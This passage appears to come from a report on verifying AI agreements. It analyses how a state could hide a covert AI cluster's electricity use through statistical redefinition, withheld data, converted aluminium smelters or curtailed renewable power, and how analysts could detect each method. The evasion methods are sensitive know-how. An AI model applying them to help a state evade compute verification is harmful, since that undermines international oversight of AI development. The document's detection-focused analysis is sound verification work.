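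The government had not announced a new method. *China’s new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions* (Myllyvirta, 2026) found that the new figure implied about 730 million tonnes less carbon dioxide a year than the old ones. A footnote in an official report suggested that the measure now included industrial processes and left out fossil fuels used as raw materials. Myllyvirta rebuilt the total on that basis from published fuel and factory data, and it was still about 380 million tonnes higher than the new figure implied.

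Either the new definition leaves out something else or the government has gaps in its monitoring. Neither would require anyone to enter a false number. Redefining a category is easier for a host state than falsifying its figures, because the change may be legal and few people need to lie. Myllyvirta caught China's change within three months, but only because China kept publishing the fuel and output data.

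None of these cases shows a government deliberately hiding one large electricity user. Small mines went uncounted, local officials protected their careers, and the centre moved its own target. (The secret nuclear plants of the Cold War are a likelier place to find an example.)

These cases are also weak evidence that outsiders would notice a cluster, because the errors were so much larger than a cluster's consumption. The 747 million tonnes of coal would supply about 700 reference clusters, and the upward revision for 2012 would supply more than 550. If a coal plant emits about 0.95 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the 730 million tonnes in the carbon figures equal the yearly emissions from powering nearly 300. Even discrepancies this large could last for years. Guan and colleagues remark that hardly anyone had discussed the gap that reopened after 2005, although the bureau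 had published both sets of figures. These cases also include only the errors that somebody found. A discrepancy of a million tonnes, roughly one cluster's coal, could have been in the same tables throughout without any outsider knowing.

Large errors in the statistics make falsification easier, as long as the cluster is small compared with them. They help most in China, where the reference cluster hardly needs hiding. In a country that uses 100 TWh a year, a false entry large enough to hide the cluster would be 2.6 per cent of all electricity, and outsiders would have a fair chance of finding a record that contradicts it.

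### Withholding the figures

A government can avoid contradiction by withholding the figures. Nobody has to invent a number, and few people need to know why a table has disappeared.

Russia has withheld energy statistics on a large scale since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That April its energy ministry restricted access to oil and gas statistics, saying others could use them to put pressure on the Russian market, according to JPT's *Russia Says It Is Limiting Oil Data Access To Protect Local Market*. In June the ministry's data unit stopped publishing reports on gas output by company and industrial gas use by region, according to Interfax's *CDU TEK stops disclosing data on gas, coal, oil refining, drilling* (2022).

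A February 2023 law then allowed the Russian government to suspend publication of any economic statistic. OSW's *The credibility of Russian economic statistics is a growing problem* (2023) reports that the government used it two months later to stop publishing oil and gas output for a year. The government has kept renewing the ban, most recently until April 2027, according to Interfax's *Russian govt extends prohibition on disclosing oil and gas production statistics* (2026). Interfax's *Russia completely stops disclosing data on oil product production* (2024) reported that by August 2024 Russia had also stopped publishing diesel and fuel oil output.

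Russia's electricity totals are still public. Enerdata's *Russia's power consumption dipped by 0.8% in 2025, generation fell by 1.2%* cites the grid operator's figure of 1,161 TWh for consumption in 2025, and the operator was still giving growth rates to reporters in May 2026, according to Interfax's *Growth in electricity consumption in Russia since start of year* (2026). Fuel delivery records expose understated generation, and Russia no longer publishes those figures for gas, the main fuel of its power stations. It had other reasons for withholding them, chiefly sanctions, but their absence would still help hide a covert cluster.

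China has stopped publishing many data series without a general ban. *How Bad Is China's Economy?*, a Wall Street Journal analysis by Feng and Douglas, counted hundreds of discontinued data points, from land sales to soy sauce production, mostly with no reason given. In 2020 five large power companies stopped sharing their daily coal use, which analysts had relied on, according to the South China Morning Post. In June 2024 the National Energy Administration removed the running hours of wind and solar plants from its monthly release, according to Dialogue Earth's *Clean energy use data missing from gov release*. Multiplying running hours by capacity gives a plant type's output, so the hours are a quick check on generation.

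The Chinese data are only partly missing. Figures for the share of wind and solar power that goes to waste were still available in 2026, and they had enough regional detail for Energy Connects' *China’s Wasting Too Much Renewable Power as Curtailments Rise* to name Tibet and Gansu among the worst places.

Statistics also disappear for ordinary reasons. Statistics Finland cancelled eight energy releases planned for 2026, including its first electricity figures for 2025, because it was short of resources and was rebuilding its computer system, according to its *Energy supply and consumption*. Ukraine closed most of its energy data to the public for security reasons when Russia invaded, according to the Ukrainian research group DiXi Group, and it closed more in late 2024. In a notice in *Energy balance* (2025), the State Statistics Service of Ukraine postponed publication of the balance without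 setting a new date.

A missing table is weaker evidence of concealment if honest governments often withhold such tables too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one country in 50 is hiding a cluster, and that half of those countries stop publishing a key electricity series. If only 1 per cent of honest countries also stop, about half of the countries with a missing series are hiding a cluster. If 20 per cent of honest countries stop, only about one in 20 is. Given the cases of Russia, Ukraine and the hundreds of lost Chinese series, 20 per cent is probably nearer the truth than 1 per cent, so a missing series alone is poor evidence of a hidden cluster.

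Analysts can learn more from the timing. Governments often seem to stop publishing a series just after its figures turn bad. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), Russia's finance ministry stopped publishing details of federal spending in May 2022, right after the April figures showed military spending of 630 billion roubles, up from 275 billion a year earlier. Operating hours for China's wind and solar plants disappeared from the release after the figures for the first four months of 2024 showed a fall of 77 hours for wind and 42 for solar from a year before. According to the article quoted on hsu.cy, a 2020 paper by Holz, a Hong Kong academic, found that China's statistics bureau removes data that expose poor quality at times when the figures should show a slowdown.

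A careful host state would stop publishing the relevant series a year or two before the cluster started, so that the last published figures looked normal. It would probably also suspend many series at once, as Russia did. If a government had published everything for decades and then dropped only one province's regional balance soon after signing an AI agreement, analysts would know to look at that province.

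## Could closing an aluminium smelter free the power unnoticed?

A government needs false entries only because the cluster adds 2.6 TWh to what its power stations must generate. If the government shut down something that already used 2.6 TWh and gave that electricity to the cluster, generation, fuel use and total consumption would not change.

Among industrial plants, an aluminium smelter is the closest match to an AI cluster in how it uses electricity. A strong current passes through a bath of molten salts at about 960 °C and splits the alumina (aluminium oxide refined from bauxite ore) dissolved in it. The oxygen combines with carbon from the anodes and leaves as carbon dioxide, while molten aluminium collects at the bottom. These cells, or pots, are connected on a single circuit in a long row called a potline. The current has to flow day and night, because the bath begins to freeze after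 a few hours without it. A smelter's load is therefore large and flat, and the site already has the high-voltage lines and substation to carry it.

### How much metal equals one cluster

The trade publication AlCircle's *AI’s power hunger is turning aluminium into America’s new strategic weak spot* puts the electricity needed at roughly 14 megawatt-hours (MWh) per tonne of aluminium. The industry's averages for 2019, in SMM's *The International Aluminium Association issues a report on the life cycle inventory*, were 14.3 MWh worldwide and 13.5 in China. The reference cluster uses 2,628,000 MWh a year, so it equals

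2,628,000 / 14 ≈ 188,000 tonnes of metal a year

or between 184,000 and 194,000 with the other two figures. Going the other way, a smelter that makes 250,000 tonnes a year uses 3.5 TWh and draws about 400 MW.

The smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky, used almost exactly as much power as the reference cluster would need. It was making 195,000 tonnes of aluminium a year when its owner, Century Aluminum, halted it in 2022, according to Wittbecker (2022), in *CRU Aluminum*, a column by an adviser to the metals research firm CRU. At 14 MWh per tonne, that took 2.7 TWh a year, or an average of 312 MW. Hawesville had five potlines that could each make 50,000 tonnes a year, so each drew about 80 MW at full output. The reference cluster would need the power of just under four potlines.

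Newer smelters can be much larger. An Aluminum Association official quoted by S&P Global (2026) puts one smelter's use at about 11 TWh a year, enough to run four reference clusters. A state with a plant that size could power one cluster and keep three-quarters of the plant working.

Some smelters also have their own power stations. Alcoa's smelter at Warrick, Indiana, gets substantially all its electricity from the company's on-site coal plant (S&P Global, 2022). If a host state replaced a smelter like Warrick with a cluster, the same power station would burn the same coal and send its output over the same short lines. Checking fuel use against reported generation would reveal no discrepancy, because the generation figures would be true.

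### If the state announces the closure

If the host state closes the smelter openly and keeps only the cluster secret, supply in the invented country's balance stays at 300.0 TWh. But the smelter no longer reports any consumption, so the industry line falls from 125.0 to 122.4 TWh. The statistical difference rises from 1.2 to 3.8 TWh, the same as if the state had connected the cluster and left the smelter running.

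Closing a smelter openly therefore doesn't help with the energy balance. It does save the state from building a power station and explaining extra fuel, and it avoids a jump in total demand. But analysts who know that the smelter has shut may notice that total demand doesn't reflect the closure. Kazakhstan's consumption grew by 4.6 TWh in 2025. If a smelter of this size had closed there and nothing had replaced it, growth would have been nearer 2 TWh, so analysts who knew of such a closure could ask who was using the other 2.6 TWh. To remove the gap, officials would have to add 2.6 TWh to the figures for homes or shops, with all the conflicts that a false entry creates.

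The Hawesville smelter is being publicly converted into an AI data centre, which gives some idea of how much of a smelter's grid connection a cluster can use and how long the conversion takes. Century Aluminum (2022) announced on 22 June 2022 that it would begin idling the plant on 27 June for nine to twelve months because of energy prices. It sent layoff notices to 628 workers and never restarted the plant. People were still discussing a restart a few months before the sale, according to WKU Public Radio's *Data center developer purchases former western Kentucky aluminum smelter* (2026). The buyer was TeraWulf, which began in cryptocurrency mining.

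TeraWulf got nearly all of the smelter's old grid connection. In an energy plan filed with the state of Kentucky in August 2026, the company described a 482 MW data centre on the transmission lines that used to serve the smelter. The electricity will come from the regional wholesale market, not from the local cooperative's own power stations. The company's *Our Sites* page assigns 401 MW of the total to computing. With cooling and other uses included, the total is 1.2 times the computing power, the same factor that Epoch AI uses for the biggest cloud companies. The first capacity should open in 2027, five years after the smelter stopped but little more than a year after the sale.

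The change was very public. Century announced the closure and the sale, the AI company Anthropic signed a twenty-year lease in July 2026, and Kentucky's regulators approved the supply contract in August, according to w.media's *Kentucky regulators approve 482 MW power deal for TeraWulf’s Justified Data Campus*. A secretive state could suppress nearly all of this, but it would have more trouble hiding the physical and financial changes. TeraWulf expects to need 800 to 1,000 construction workers and $3.5 to 4 billion for the buildings and site works, and then about 95 permanent staff of its own (Anthropic will add some), where the smelter had more than 600. The cooperative that owns the lines had lost about $40 million in transmission fees since 2022. If a smelter has supposedly closed but the network company's fees from that site do not fall, something else there is using the lines.

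The conversion at Rockdale, Texas, is older and larger. Alcoa built its own power plants there, beginning with three of 95 MW, to run what was once the country's largest aluminium smelter, according to Marketplace's *Central Texas town hopes crypto mining replaces lost jobs* (2022). The last power plant had shut by early 2018. Texas Standard's *Rockdale* reported that the county lost 30 per cent of its tax revenue when Alcoa shut down. Tully's *Meet the 'King of Bitcoin Mining'* (2022) recounts that the Chinese company Bitmain planned a giant bitcoin mine in the old smelter, but that the plan failed.

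Other miners then took over the substations and transformers that Alcoa's smelter had used. Earthjustice's *The Impacts of Cryptomining* reports that by April 2023 two mines in Rockdale, a town of 5,600 people, were using 450 MW and 170 MW, together twice as much as the reference cluster. Riot, which owns the larger mine, has since begun to rent part of the site for AI. Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease* describes a lease of 191 MW to an unnamed AI laboratory.

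### If the state hides the closure

A careful state might stop the smelter but have it keep filing returns as though it were running. The returns would still show 2.6 TWh of electricity use and 188,000 tonnes of metal produced. Every line of the electricity balance would keep its usual value, and fuel use would match generation. Analysts who look only at electricity could not find the cluster.

The metal, however, does not exist, and a mass balance can show that. (A mass balance compares the weight of material that goes into a process with the weight that comes out.) The reaction in the pots is

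2 Al₂O₃ + 3 C → 4 Al + 3 CO₂

and the atomic weights fix the proportions: each tonne of aluminium takes at least 1.89 tonnes of alumina and 0.33 tonnes of carbon. Real smelters use about 1.93 and a little over 0.4. A smelter making 188,000 tonnes therefore takes in about 363,000 tonnes of alumina a year, or 1,000 tonnes a day, along with some 75,000 tonnes of anode carbon. Analysts can estimate how much metal a country really made:

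metal made = (alumina refined + imports − exports − added stocks − other uses) / 1.93

Analysts then compare the answer with reported output. A country might report 500,000 tonnes of aluminium a year from two smelters after secretly shutting the one that made 188,000. Its reported output would need 965,000 tonnes of alumina, but it would receive only 602,000. If analysts know the alumina supply to within 3 per cent, or 29,000 tonnes, the gap is more than twelve times the error. In the electricity accounts of a country the size of Kazakhstan, the same swap would leave a gap only 4.2 times the error, even if the state had not covered it up.

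China produces close to 45 million tonnes of aluminium a year, which takes about 87 million tonnes of alumina. A 1 per cent error in the alumina figure is 870,000 tonnes, more than twice what the closed smelter would have used. China also refines most of its own alumina, so there is often no foreign customs record to check.

The state could keep buying alumina that it didn't need. At $350 a tonne this would cost about $127 million a year, and the stockpile would grow by some 360,000 cubic metres annually unless the alumina was dumped or sold abroad, where another country's customs would record it. Factories that make cans and cables would also still need the 188,000 tonnes of metal that the smelter reported but no longer made, worth perhaps $470 million at $2,500 a tonne. Secret imports could supply them but would leave a record in the exporting country.

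Outsiders' chances of noticing the closure depend on who supplies the data. The industry's own statistics, such as the International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Production*, come from voluntary company reports, which the institute merges into regional totals so that no single company's output shows. For China and for producers that don't report, the institute relies on estimates or outside sources, including China's industry association and CRU. A false return from one smelter would be easy to miss in such a total. The 16,000 tonnes a month it would add are 0.4 per cent of what China and the non-reporting regions made in September 2025, going by the figures in SMM's *IAI Releases September Global Primary Aluminum Production Data* (2025).

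Analysts at firms like CRU track individual smelters and are probably the more serious threat to the state's secrecy. Within two days of Century announcing the Hawesville shutdown, Wittbecker had published the number and size of its potlines. Traders pay for this information because they lose money when metal they expected doesn't arrive. Alumina and anode suppliers would also notice that a customer had stopped ordering, and the several hundred people who used to work on the potlines would all know that the smelter had closed.

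### Gases and heat from a working smelter

Smelters also release gases that few other industries emit. When a pot runs short of dissolved alumina, its voltage jumps and the bath reacts with the anode to make two perfluorocarbons, CF₄ and C₂F₆ (International Aluminium Institute, *Perfluorocarbon (PFC) Emissions*). The other main source is factories that make chips and flat screens, which emit them in different proportions. *Substantial increase in perfluorocarbons CF4 (PFC-14) and C2F6 (PFC-116) emissions in China* (An, Prinn and colleagues, 2024) gives a ratio of C₂F₆ to CF₄ below 0.1 for aluminium and above 0.4 for electronics. Running chips in a data centre produces neither gas, so a smelter's emissions should stop when a cluster replaces it.

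An and colleagues measured both gases at nine stations across China and used a wind model to work out where they came from. CF₄ emissions closely matched the locations of aluminium production and totalled 8,300 tonnes in 2021, with a likely range of 7,700 to 8,900. In the years that overlapped, China's official reports covered only 34 to 41 per cent of the measured amount. Air measurements can therefore reveal a large error in a government's figures without help from its statisticians.

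The closure of a single smelter would be much harder to detect. China made about 38.5 million tonnes of aluminium in 2021. If all the country's CF₄ came from that production, each tonne of metal released roughly 0.2 kilograms. At that rate, the smelter that the cluster replaces would emit about 40 tonnes of CF₄ a year, while the uncertainty in the national total is 600 tonnes either way. Emissions also fall when operators run their pots better, so a small drop could have that cause instead of a closure.

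A closure is much easier to detect when a monitoring station is nearby and the region has few smelters. Fraser's *PFC emissions from Australian & global aluminium production* reports that stations at Cape Grim and Aspendale in Australia regularly picked up the plumes of three smelters, at Portland, Point Henry and Bell Bay. Together the three made 0.8 million tonnes of aluminium a year. The Australian Department of Agriculture's *Australian and global Synthetic Greenhouse Gas Emissions* gives emissions per tonne of aluminium for 2005 to 2018, which scientists derived from readings taken at a distance like these. If one of these smelters had shut secretly, the stations would have stopped detecting its plume when the wind blew from that direction, and a few months of readings would probably have been enough to show it.

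Most of the world has no such coverage. Püschel, Vojta and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of tetrafluoromethane (CF4) and hexafluoroethane (C2F6) emissions*, used 52 stations to estimate emissions by region and attributed 81 per cent of global CF₄ emissions to aluminium. But their network is weak in South America, Africa, India and maritime South-East Asia. The last two years of their data are also sparser, mainly because readings from the Chinese government's stations were unavailable. The stations best placed to check a state's smelters are usually on its own territory, and the state can withhold their readings as easily as it can withhold coal delivery figures.

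Heat is harder to hide from outsiders, but also harder to interpret. A smelter stores a little under half of its electricity in the metal as chemical energy and gives off the rest as heat, mostly through the roofs of its long potrooms. A cluster turns all of its electricity into heat, which leaves through chillers and cooling towers at a much lower temperature. A site that replaced a smelter with a cluster would still be warm, and might give off more heat than before, but the warm spots would be in different places.

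Satellites can detect some signs that a smelter has closed. *Global Satellite Monitoring of Exothermic Industrial Activity via Infrared Emissions* (Elvidge, Zhizhin and colleagues, 2023) describes a nightly record of hot industrial sites and gas flares that goes back to 2012. The record works best on exposed flames and furnaces, and smelter pots sit under hoods inside a building, so a potroom is probably a poor target. Sharper thermal images can reveal more. *FusionNet* (2025), a study of Chinese cement plants, notes that ordinary images can locate a plant but are much worse at showing whether it is running, which thermal data help to determine.

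In December 2025, the British company SatVu published a thermal image of the Rockdale bitcoin site with a resolution of 3.5 metres (SatVu, 2025). The image shows heat at the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and SatVu claims that it makes clear which parts of the site are active and which are dormant. SatVu has an interest in that claim because it sells such images, and it did not estimate the site's megawatts. But a former smelter with cold potrooms and a row of hot chillers would be very hard to pass off as a working smelter. If the state moved the cluster elsewhere and sent the freed power there over the grid, the potrooms would still be cold while the returns listed 188,000 tonnes of metal.

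### Other heavy industries

Other industries also use terawatt-hours of electricity. The energy-per-tonne figures below are rounded engineering values, and individual plants differ from them by a fifth or more.

| Product | MWh per tonne | Output lost to free 2.6 TWh (tonnes a year) | Load pattern | What would show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aluminium | 14 | 188,000 | Flat | Alumina, PFC gases, missing metal |
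| Polysilicon | 55 | 48,000 | Flat | Missing supply to solar-panel makers |
| Ferrosilicon | 8.5 | 310,000 | Fairly flat | Furnace heat, quartz and coke deliveries |
| Chlorine | 2.5 | 1,050,000 | Flat, but adjustable | Idle chemical plants next door |
| Steel from electric furnaces | 0.45 | 5,800,000 | Large swings every hour or so | Scrap deliveries, furnace heat, missing steel |

Closing electric steel mills is a poor way to free power for a cluster. Their furnaces melt scrap in batches, so their demand jumps up and down. The state would also have to close several big mills, and in most countries the construction industry would notice the lost output.

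Chlorine plants electrolyse salt water, and their load is steadier. But chlorine is dangerous to transport, so manufacturers mostly use it next door to make PVC and other chemicals, and shutting a million tonnes of capacity would stop those plants too. Ferrosilicon, an alloy that steelmakers add to molten steel, comes from furnaces of perhaps 20 to 60 MW each. A state would need to close five to fifteen of them, probably at several sites, and none of those sites would have a grid connection big enough for the whole cluster. But metals analysts follow these small plants less closely than they follow aluminium smelters, and a few closures among many would attract little notice.

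Polysilicon, the refined silicon in solar panels, is the only one of the four that rivals aluminium. A plant that makes 100,000 tonnes a year uses about 5.5 TWh, or a constant 630 MW, so closing half of it would free enough power for the reference cluster. It gives off no gas that would reveal its output as CF₄ does for a smelter. Chinese manufacturers have built far more capacity than the solar industry can use, so a half-idle plant with a large grid connection is unremarkable there. But few other countries make polysilicon on this scale, and in China the reference cluster's electricity use is already far smaller than the errors in the national figures.

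### How much cover ordinary closures give

Aluminium smelters often close for reasons unrelated to hidden clusters. The United States had 25 in 2000 and has four today, according to S&P Global. An Alcoa executive told investors in December 2025 that a smelter needs power at $30 to $40 per megawatt-hour, while data centres were paying more than $100. At 14 MWh per tonne, paying the data centres' price would add about $900 to the cost of each tonne of metal. *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access* (Plautz, 2026) reports that three American smelters closed in less than two years.

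Europe's energy crisis had shut 1.2 million tonnes of aluminium capacity by May 2023, half of the EU's total, according to Century's chief executive, quoted by S&P Global. That capacity would use 17 TWh a year, enough for six reference clusters. Producers in Yunnan, China, were cutting output at the same time. China has capped its aluminium capacity at 45 million tonnes since 2018 to force the industry to modernise, according to S&P Global. Output is now almost at the cap, so a company generally has to retire an old smelter to open a new one, which makes closures there routine.

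A smelter closure is therefore weak evidence of a hidden AI cluster, even if the site's substation stays energised. Hawesville's was still energised in 2026, nearly four years after the last potline stopped. Analysts can learn more by tracing where the electricity went. After an ordinary closure, the load at the site falls by hundreds of megawatts, the network company loses the smelter's fees, and either generation drops or some identifiable customer takes the power.

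The state could also pick a smelter that had closed years before the state signed the agreement. The site would still have its power lines, and there would be no recent fall in metal output to explain and no workforce to keep quiet. But the country's power stations would already have cut their output or found other customers. The cluster would be new demand, and its 2.6 TWh would appear as a sudden rise in generation and fuel use, just as it would if the cluster were built on an empty field.

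## Could wasted wind, solar and hydropower supply the cluster off the books?

Wherever the state puts its cluster, the cluster raises fuel use only if power stations burn fuel to supply it. Many grids have unused wind, solar and hydroelectric power that would cost almost nothing to produce, and the state might run the cluster on that.

When the grid can't take all the power a plant could generate, the plant produces less, which engineers call curtailment. Wind farm operators turn the blades out of the wind, and the electronics at a solar farm draw less power from the panels. At a dam, surplus water runs over the spillway instead of through the turbines, which is known as spilling.

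Curtailment often happens because the windiest and sunniest places are far from the cities, and the power lines between them reach capacity. Low demand is another cause. According to Energy Connects, China wastes more power early in the year partly because winter is windy and factories close for the Lunar New Year. Dams spill in the wet season, when rivers bring more water than the reservoirs can hold or the turbines can use.

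Renewable power is also wasted because other power stations keep running. A coal unit has a minimum output below which it must shut down, and restarting it is expensive. Qin and Shearer (2026), in *Built for backup, contracted to run*, add that Chinese coal plants must sign contracts in advance for 60 to 70 per cent of the previous year's deliveries, which gives them little reason to cut output to make room for renewables. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China’s CO2 climbs 2% in early 2026*, thinks this inflexibility matters more in China than a shortage of transmission lines.

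The electricity balance doesn't include power that wind farms could have generated but didn't. Suppose the invented country's wind farms waste 5 TWh a year in this way, and the state secretly sends 2.6 TWh of that to the cluster. True generation rises by 2.6 TWh, but if the wind farms report only what they send to the grid, the published figure and the statistical difference don't change. Wind farms burn no fuel, so there are no fuel records to contradict the published figure. If the cluster connects on the wind farm's side of the grid meter, the meter still correctly records what the farm sends to the grid.

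### How much electricity goes to waste

China wastes far more wind and solar power than a covert cluster could use. Qin and Shearer put wind and solar curtailment in the first half of 2026 at 360 TWh, or 26.1 per cent of what the plants could have produced. The official rates are much lower, at 8.6 per cent for solar and 9.1 per cent for wind (Howe and Varadhan 2026, Reuters), which works out at about 100 TWh. The last column of the table below compares the wasted energy with what the reference cluster would use over the same months.

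| Place and period (2026) | Wasted (TWh) | Rate | Cluster's use as a share of the waste |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China, January–June, Qin and Shearer's estimate | 360 | 26.1% | 0.4% |
| China, January–June, from official rates | about 100 | about 9% | 1.3% |
| India, April–June, solar only | 8.13 | 14% | 8% |
| Australia's main grid, January–June | 2.93 | 7% | 44% |
| Japan, January–June | 2.35 | 4% | 55% |

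(Howe and Varadhan give the figures for the last three countries.)

A 300 MW cluster in Australia or Japan would need about half of the country's wasted electricity, which comes from hundreds of sites at different hours. Only a few countries waste enough in one region to supply such a cluster.

China's waste is mostly in the north and west. Qin and Shearer estimate waste rates of 15 to 30 per cent in Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Qinghai, Gansu and Ningxia over the twelve months to June 2026, compared with less than 3 per cent in four eastern provinces. Those five regions accounted for 46 per cent of the national waste in June. If that share was typical of the half-year, they wasted an average of 33 TWh each, 25 times what the cluster would use.

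The latest official provincial rates are older. Power Technology reported that Tibet curtailed about a third of both its wind and solar power in the first half of 2025, up from 5 per cent or less in 2024, and that Qinghai curtailed 15.2 per cent of its solar power. But a high rate doesn't always mean a large amount. A province would need about 5,000 MW of solar panels to waste 2.6 TWh a year at Tibet's rate, and Tibet's power system is very small (Myllyvirta and Qin, 2026, *What drove China’s historic drop in power-sector emissions?*).

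Waste can also fall quickly. The Japan Times (2025) reports that Gansu wasted nearly half its wind power for six months in 2016, far more than the worst provinces were losing in 2025. A state that planned a cluster around Gansu's surplus in 2016 might have found it gone a few years later. Howe and Varadhan quote an analyst at the consultancy Wood Mackenzie who expects the present pressure to last until the end of the decade.

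### A constant load on an unsteady supply

The surplus comes and goes, while the reference cluster needs 300 MW at every hour. If surplus power is available for a share *h* of the hours in a year, a cluster that runs only then must be larger to do the same work:

cluster size = 300 MW / *h*

The shares in this table are rough assumptions, and local conditions could change them a good deal.

| Surplus from | Share of hours | Cluster needed (MW) | H100-equivalents needed, using H100s |
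| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar, six hours around noon | 0.25 | 1,200 | 600,000–680,000 |
| Wind, scattered over the year | 0.40 | 750 | 375,000–425,000 |
| Hydropower, five wet months | 0.42 | 720 | 360,000–410,000 |

Buying more chips to use free electricity makes no economic sense. At perhaps $30,000 per H100, quadrupling the cluster would cost about $14 billion extra. The electricity saved would be worth $130 million a year at $50 per megawatt-hour, so the extra chips would cost about as much as a century of that electricity. Chips would also be the hardest thing to get under an AI agreement. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring chips and their supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres, partly because such data centres may be hard to detect. Needing four times as many chips would make a state four times as exposed to this monitoring.

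Batteries are much cheaper. Running the 300 MW cluster through a 12-hour night takes 3.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of storage. At $100 to $200 per kilowatt-hour, the batteries would cost $360 to $720 million. The solar farms would have to supply about 650 MW for the other 12 hours, with 300 MW running the cluster and the rest recharging the batteries, which lose some of the energy. If the surplus lasted only six hours a day, the cluster would need 5.4 GWh of batteries and about 1,300 MW of surplus.

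Whether anyone would notice the batteries depends on the country. Chile more than doubled its battery storage in 2025 by adding 4 GWh, according to Howe and Varadhan. China brought more than 65 GWh into service in December 2025 alone, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China BESS installations in December surpass US 2025 total*. At that rate, China would add as much storage as the cluster needs in less than two days.

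Wind needs more storage than solar because a lull can last for days. Covering a week without wind would take 50 GWh of storage. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), where Qin works, reports in *China Energy and Emissions Trends* (2026) that unusually weak wind cut China's wind output in June 2026 by 19.7 per cent from a year before. A lull across much of China would affect any single province's surplus at least as badly.

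Of the three sources, surplus hydropower best matches a cluster's constant demand, because a river in flood runs day and night. But the surplus stops in the dry season, and running a 300 MW cluster through seven dry months would take 1.5 TWh, more than any battery could store.

A practical state would therefore use surplus power when it could and the grid the rest of the time. With five months of surplus hydropower, the cluster would take about 1.1 TWh off the books and 1.5 TWh from the grid, and the state would still have to hide the grid share. In the invented country, where the residual has an error of 1.7 TWh, this lowers the detection ratio from 1.5 to 0.9.

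### Bitcoin miners in Sichuan and Yunnan

Bitcoin miners in China did something like this openly until the government banned mining in 2021. The south-western provinces of Sichuan and Yunnan get most of their electricity from hydropower. In the wet season, from about May to October, small hydroelectric stations there produced more power than they could sell to the grid and sold the surplus cheaply to miners, some of whom set up beside the dams. In autumn, many miners moved their machines north to Xinjiang or Inner Mongolia and ran them on coal power until the next wet season.

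A large load can evidently run on seasonal surplus power, but this suits cryptocurrency mining much better than AI. Each mining machine works alone and needs only a weak internet connection, so operators can move it. An AI cluster is harder to move because its chips work together over thousands of fast cables and often depend on a cooling system built around them.

Electricity also costs far less relative to the hardware for AI than for mining. A 2020 mining machine drew about 3.3 kilowatts and cost perhaps $2,500. At $50 per megawatt-hour, a year's electricity cost about $1,450, more than half the price of the machine. For an H100, with its share of the server and cooling, a year's electricity costs about $800 to $900, or 3 per cent of the chip's price. Miners could afford to let machines sit idle when cheap power ran out, but an AI company or a government would lose far more by leaving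 its chips idle than by paying for the power.

The miners wanted cheap electricity, not secrecy. Researchers could follow their migration because mining pools, which divide the work among many machines, recorded the machines' internet addresses. A covert cluster would leave no such record. A dam that sold power to miners could supply a cluster from the same site with the same generators, and its owner may have years of practice at selling power that the grid company never sees.

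### Comparing output with the weather

A state can falsify a wind farm's output but not the wind, so outsiders can work out what the farm should have produced. Qin, Shearer and Myllyvirta all use versions of one method. They take hourly wind speed, sunshine, temperature and humidity at the locations of Chinese plants from American weather records. They fit a statistical model that links this weather to the output each province reported from 2020 to 2023, and then use the model to predict output in later years:

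missing output = expected output − reported output − reported curtailment

In the first quarter of 2026, China had 23 per cent more wind capacity than a year earlier but generated only about 1 per cent more wind power. Myllyvirta found that the weather explained about half the drop in output per turbine and about a quarter of the drop per solar panel. Reported curtailment didn't explain the rest. Over the half-year, Qin and Shearer's estimate of wasted power and the official one differ by about 260 TWh.

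This method is good for finding electricity that the official figures leave out, but it can't show where that electricity went. An idle wind farm and one secretly feeding a cluster would both report less output than the weather would suggest. Myllyvirta's explanation for the gap is that official figures count only curtailment for "system reasons" and leave out some losses from trading rules and grid-connection conditions. That is far more likely than 200 hidden clusters, but a single cluster would be only half a per cent of the gap and could still be hidden in it. A cluster that was already using surplus power before 2023 would also be harder to detect, because the model would treat the power it took as part of the normal shortfall.

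The predictions have their own errors, especially for wind. In moderate winds, a turbine's output rises with the cube of the wind speed, so a weather record with wind speeds 1 per cent too low makes the expected output up to 3 per cent too low. Normal weather varies by a similar amount. S&P Global's *Wind gusts, sunshine gains* (2026) found that in 2025 wind speeds at American wind farms were 1.2 per cent below average and sunshine at solar farms was 1.6 per cent above. Weather records also differ, and *Can Reanalysis Products Reliably Represent Solar and Wind Energy Resources* (Song, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well three global ones estimate wind and solar resources in China.

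A reasonable guess for the error in estimating a province's output over a year is 5 per cent for wind and 3 per cent for solar, with larger errors for single months. With a 5 per cent error, diverting 2.6 TWh of wind power gives a detection ratio of 3 or more only if the province's wind farms could produce no more than about 17 TWh a year. Myllyvirta and Qin report that clean generation in Inner Mongolia rose by 51 TWh in 2025 alone.

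Comparing neighbouring wind farms works better than checking one farm against the weather record, because a mistake in the record affects the estimates for all of them similarly. If one farm reports half as much output as those around it, analysts know which farm to investigate. A careful state would spread the shortfall over dozens of farms, but more managers would then have to know about the diversion.

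The state could avoid even that by reporting the cluster's electricity as curtailed, so that reported output plus reported curtailment would equal expected output. Analysts could check whether curtailment made sense at that place and time, for example whether the lines were full or nearby coal plants had cut their output. That test is weak in China because curtailment that looks odd is common there. In the five provinces with the most curtailment, coal and gas generation still grew by 2.7 per cent.

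Physical signs are harder to fake. A curtailed turbine stands still or turns slowly, so a sharp satellite image would show if blades were turning when the farm reported no output. A solar panel that delivers no power runs a few degrees hotter than one that does, because the energy stays in the panel as heat. Maintenance crews already use thermal cameras on drones to find disconnected panels. Satellites with sharp enough thermal sensors might do the same for a whole solar farm, although nobody seems to have tried it for this purpose.

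For hydropower, analysts need the flow of the river and the height the water falls:

power in MW ≈ 0.0088 × flow in cubic metres per second × height in metres

A dam 100 metres high needs about 340 cubic metres of water a second to generate 300 MW. Satellites can measure the level of a large reservoir to within tens of centimetres, but without the host state's river gauges, analysts have to estimate the flow from rainfall and snow, with a likely error of 10 to 20 per cent. For a dam that generates 10 TWh a year, that error is 1 to 2 TWh, so the cluster's annual use would be 1.3 to 2.6 times the error.

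Year-to-year changes aren't conclusive either, because rainfall varies. According to Myllyvirta and Qin, Guizhou's hydropower rose in 2025 largely because of better rains. The IEA (2026) links lower hydropower output in 2026 to El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that shifts rainfall around the world.

The spillway is a better place to look. If a dam reports spilling water it could not use, but the spillway is dry in image after image, the water is going through the turbines and somebody is using the power.

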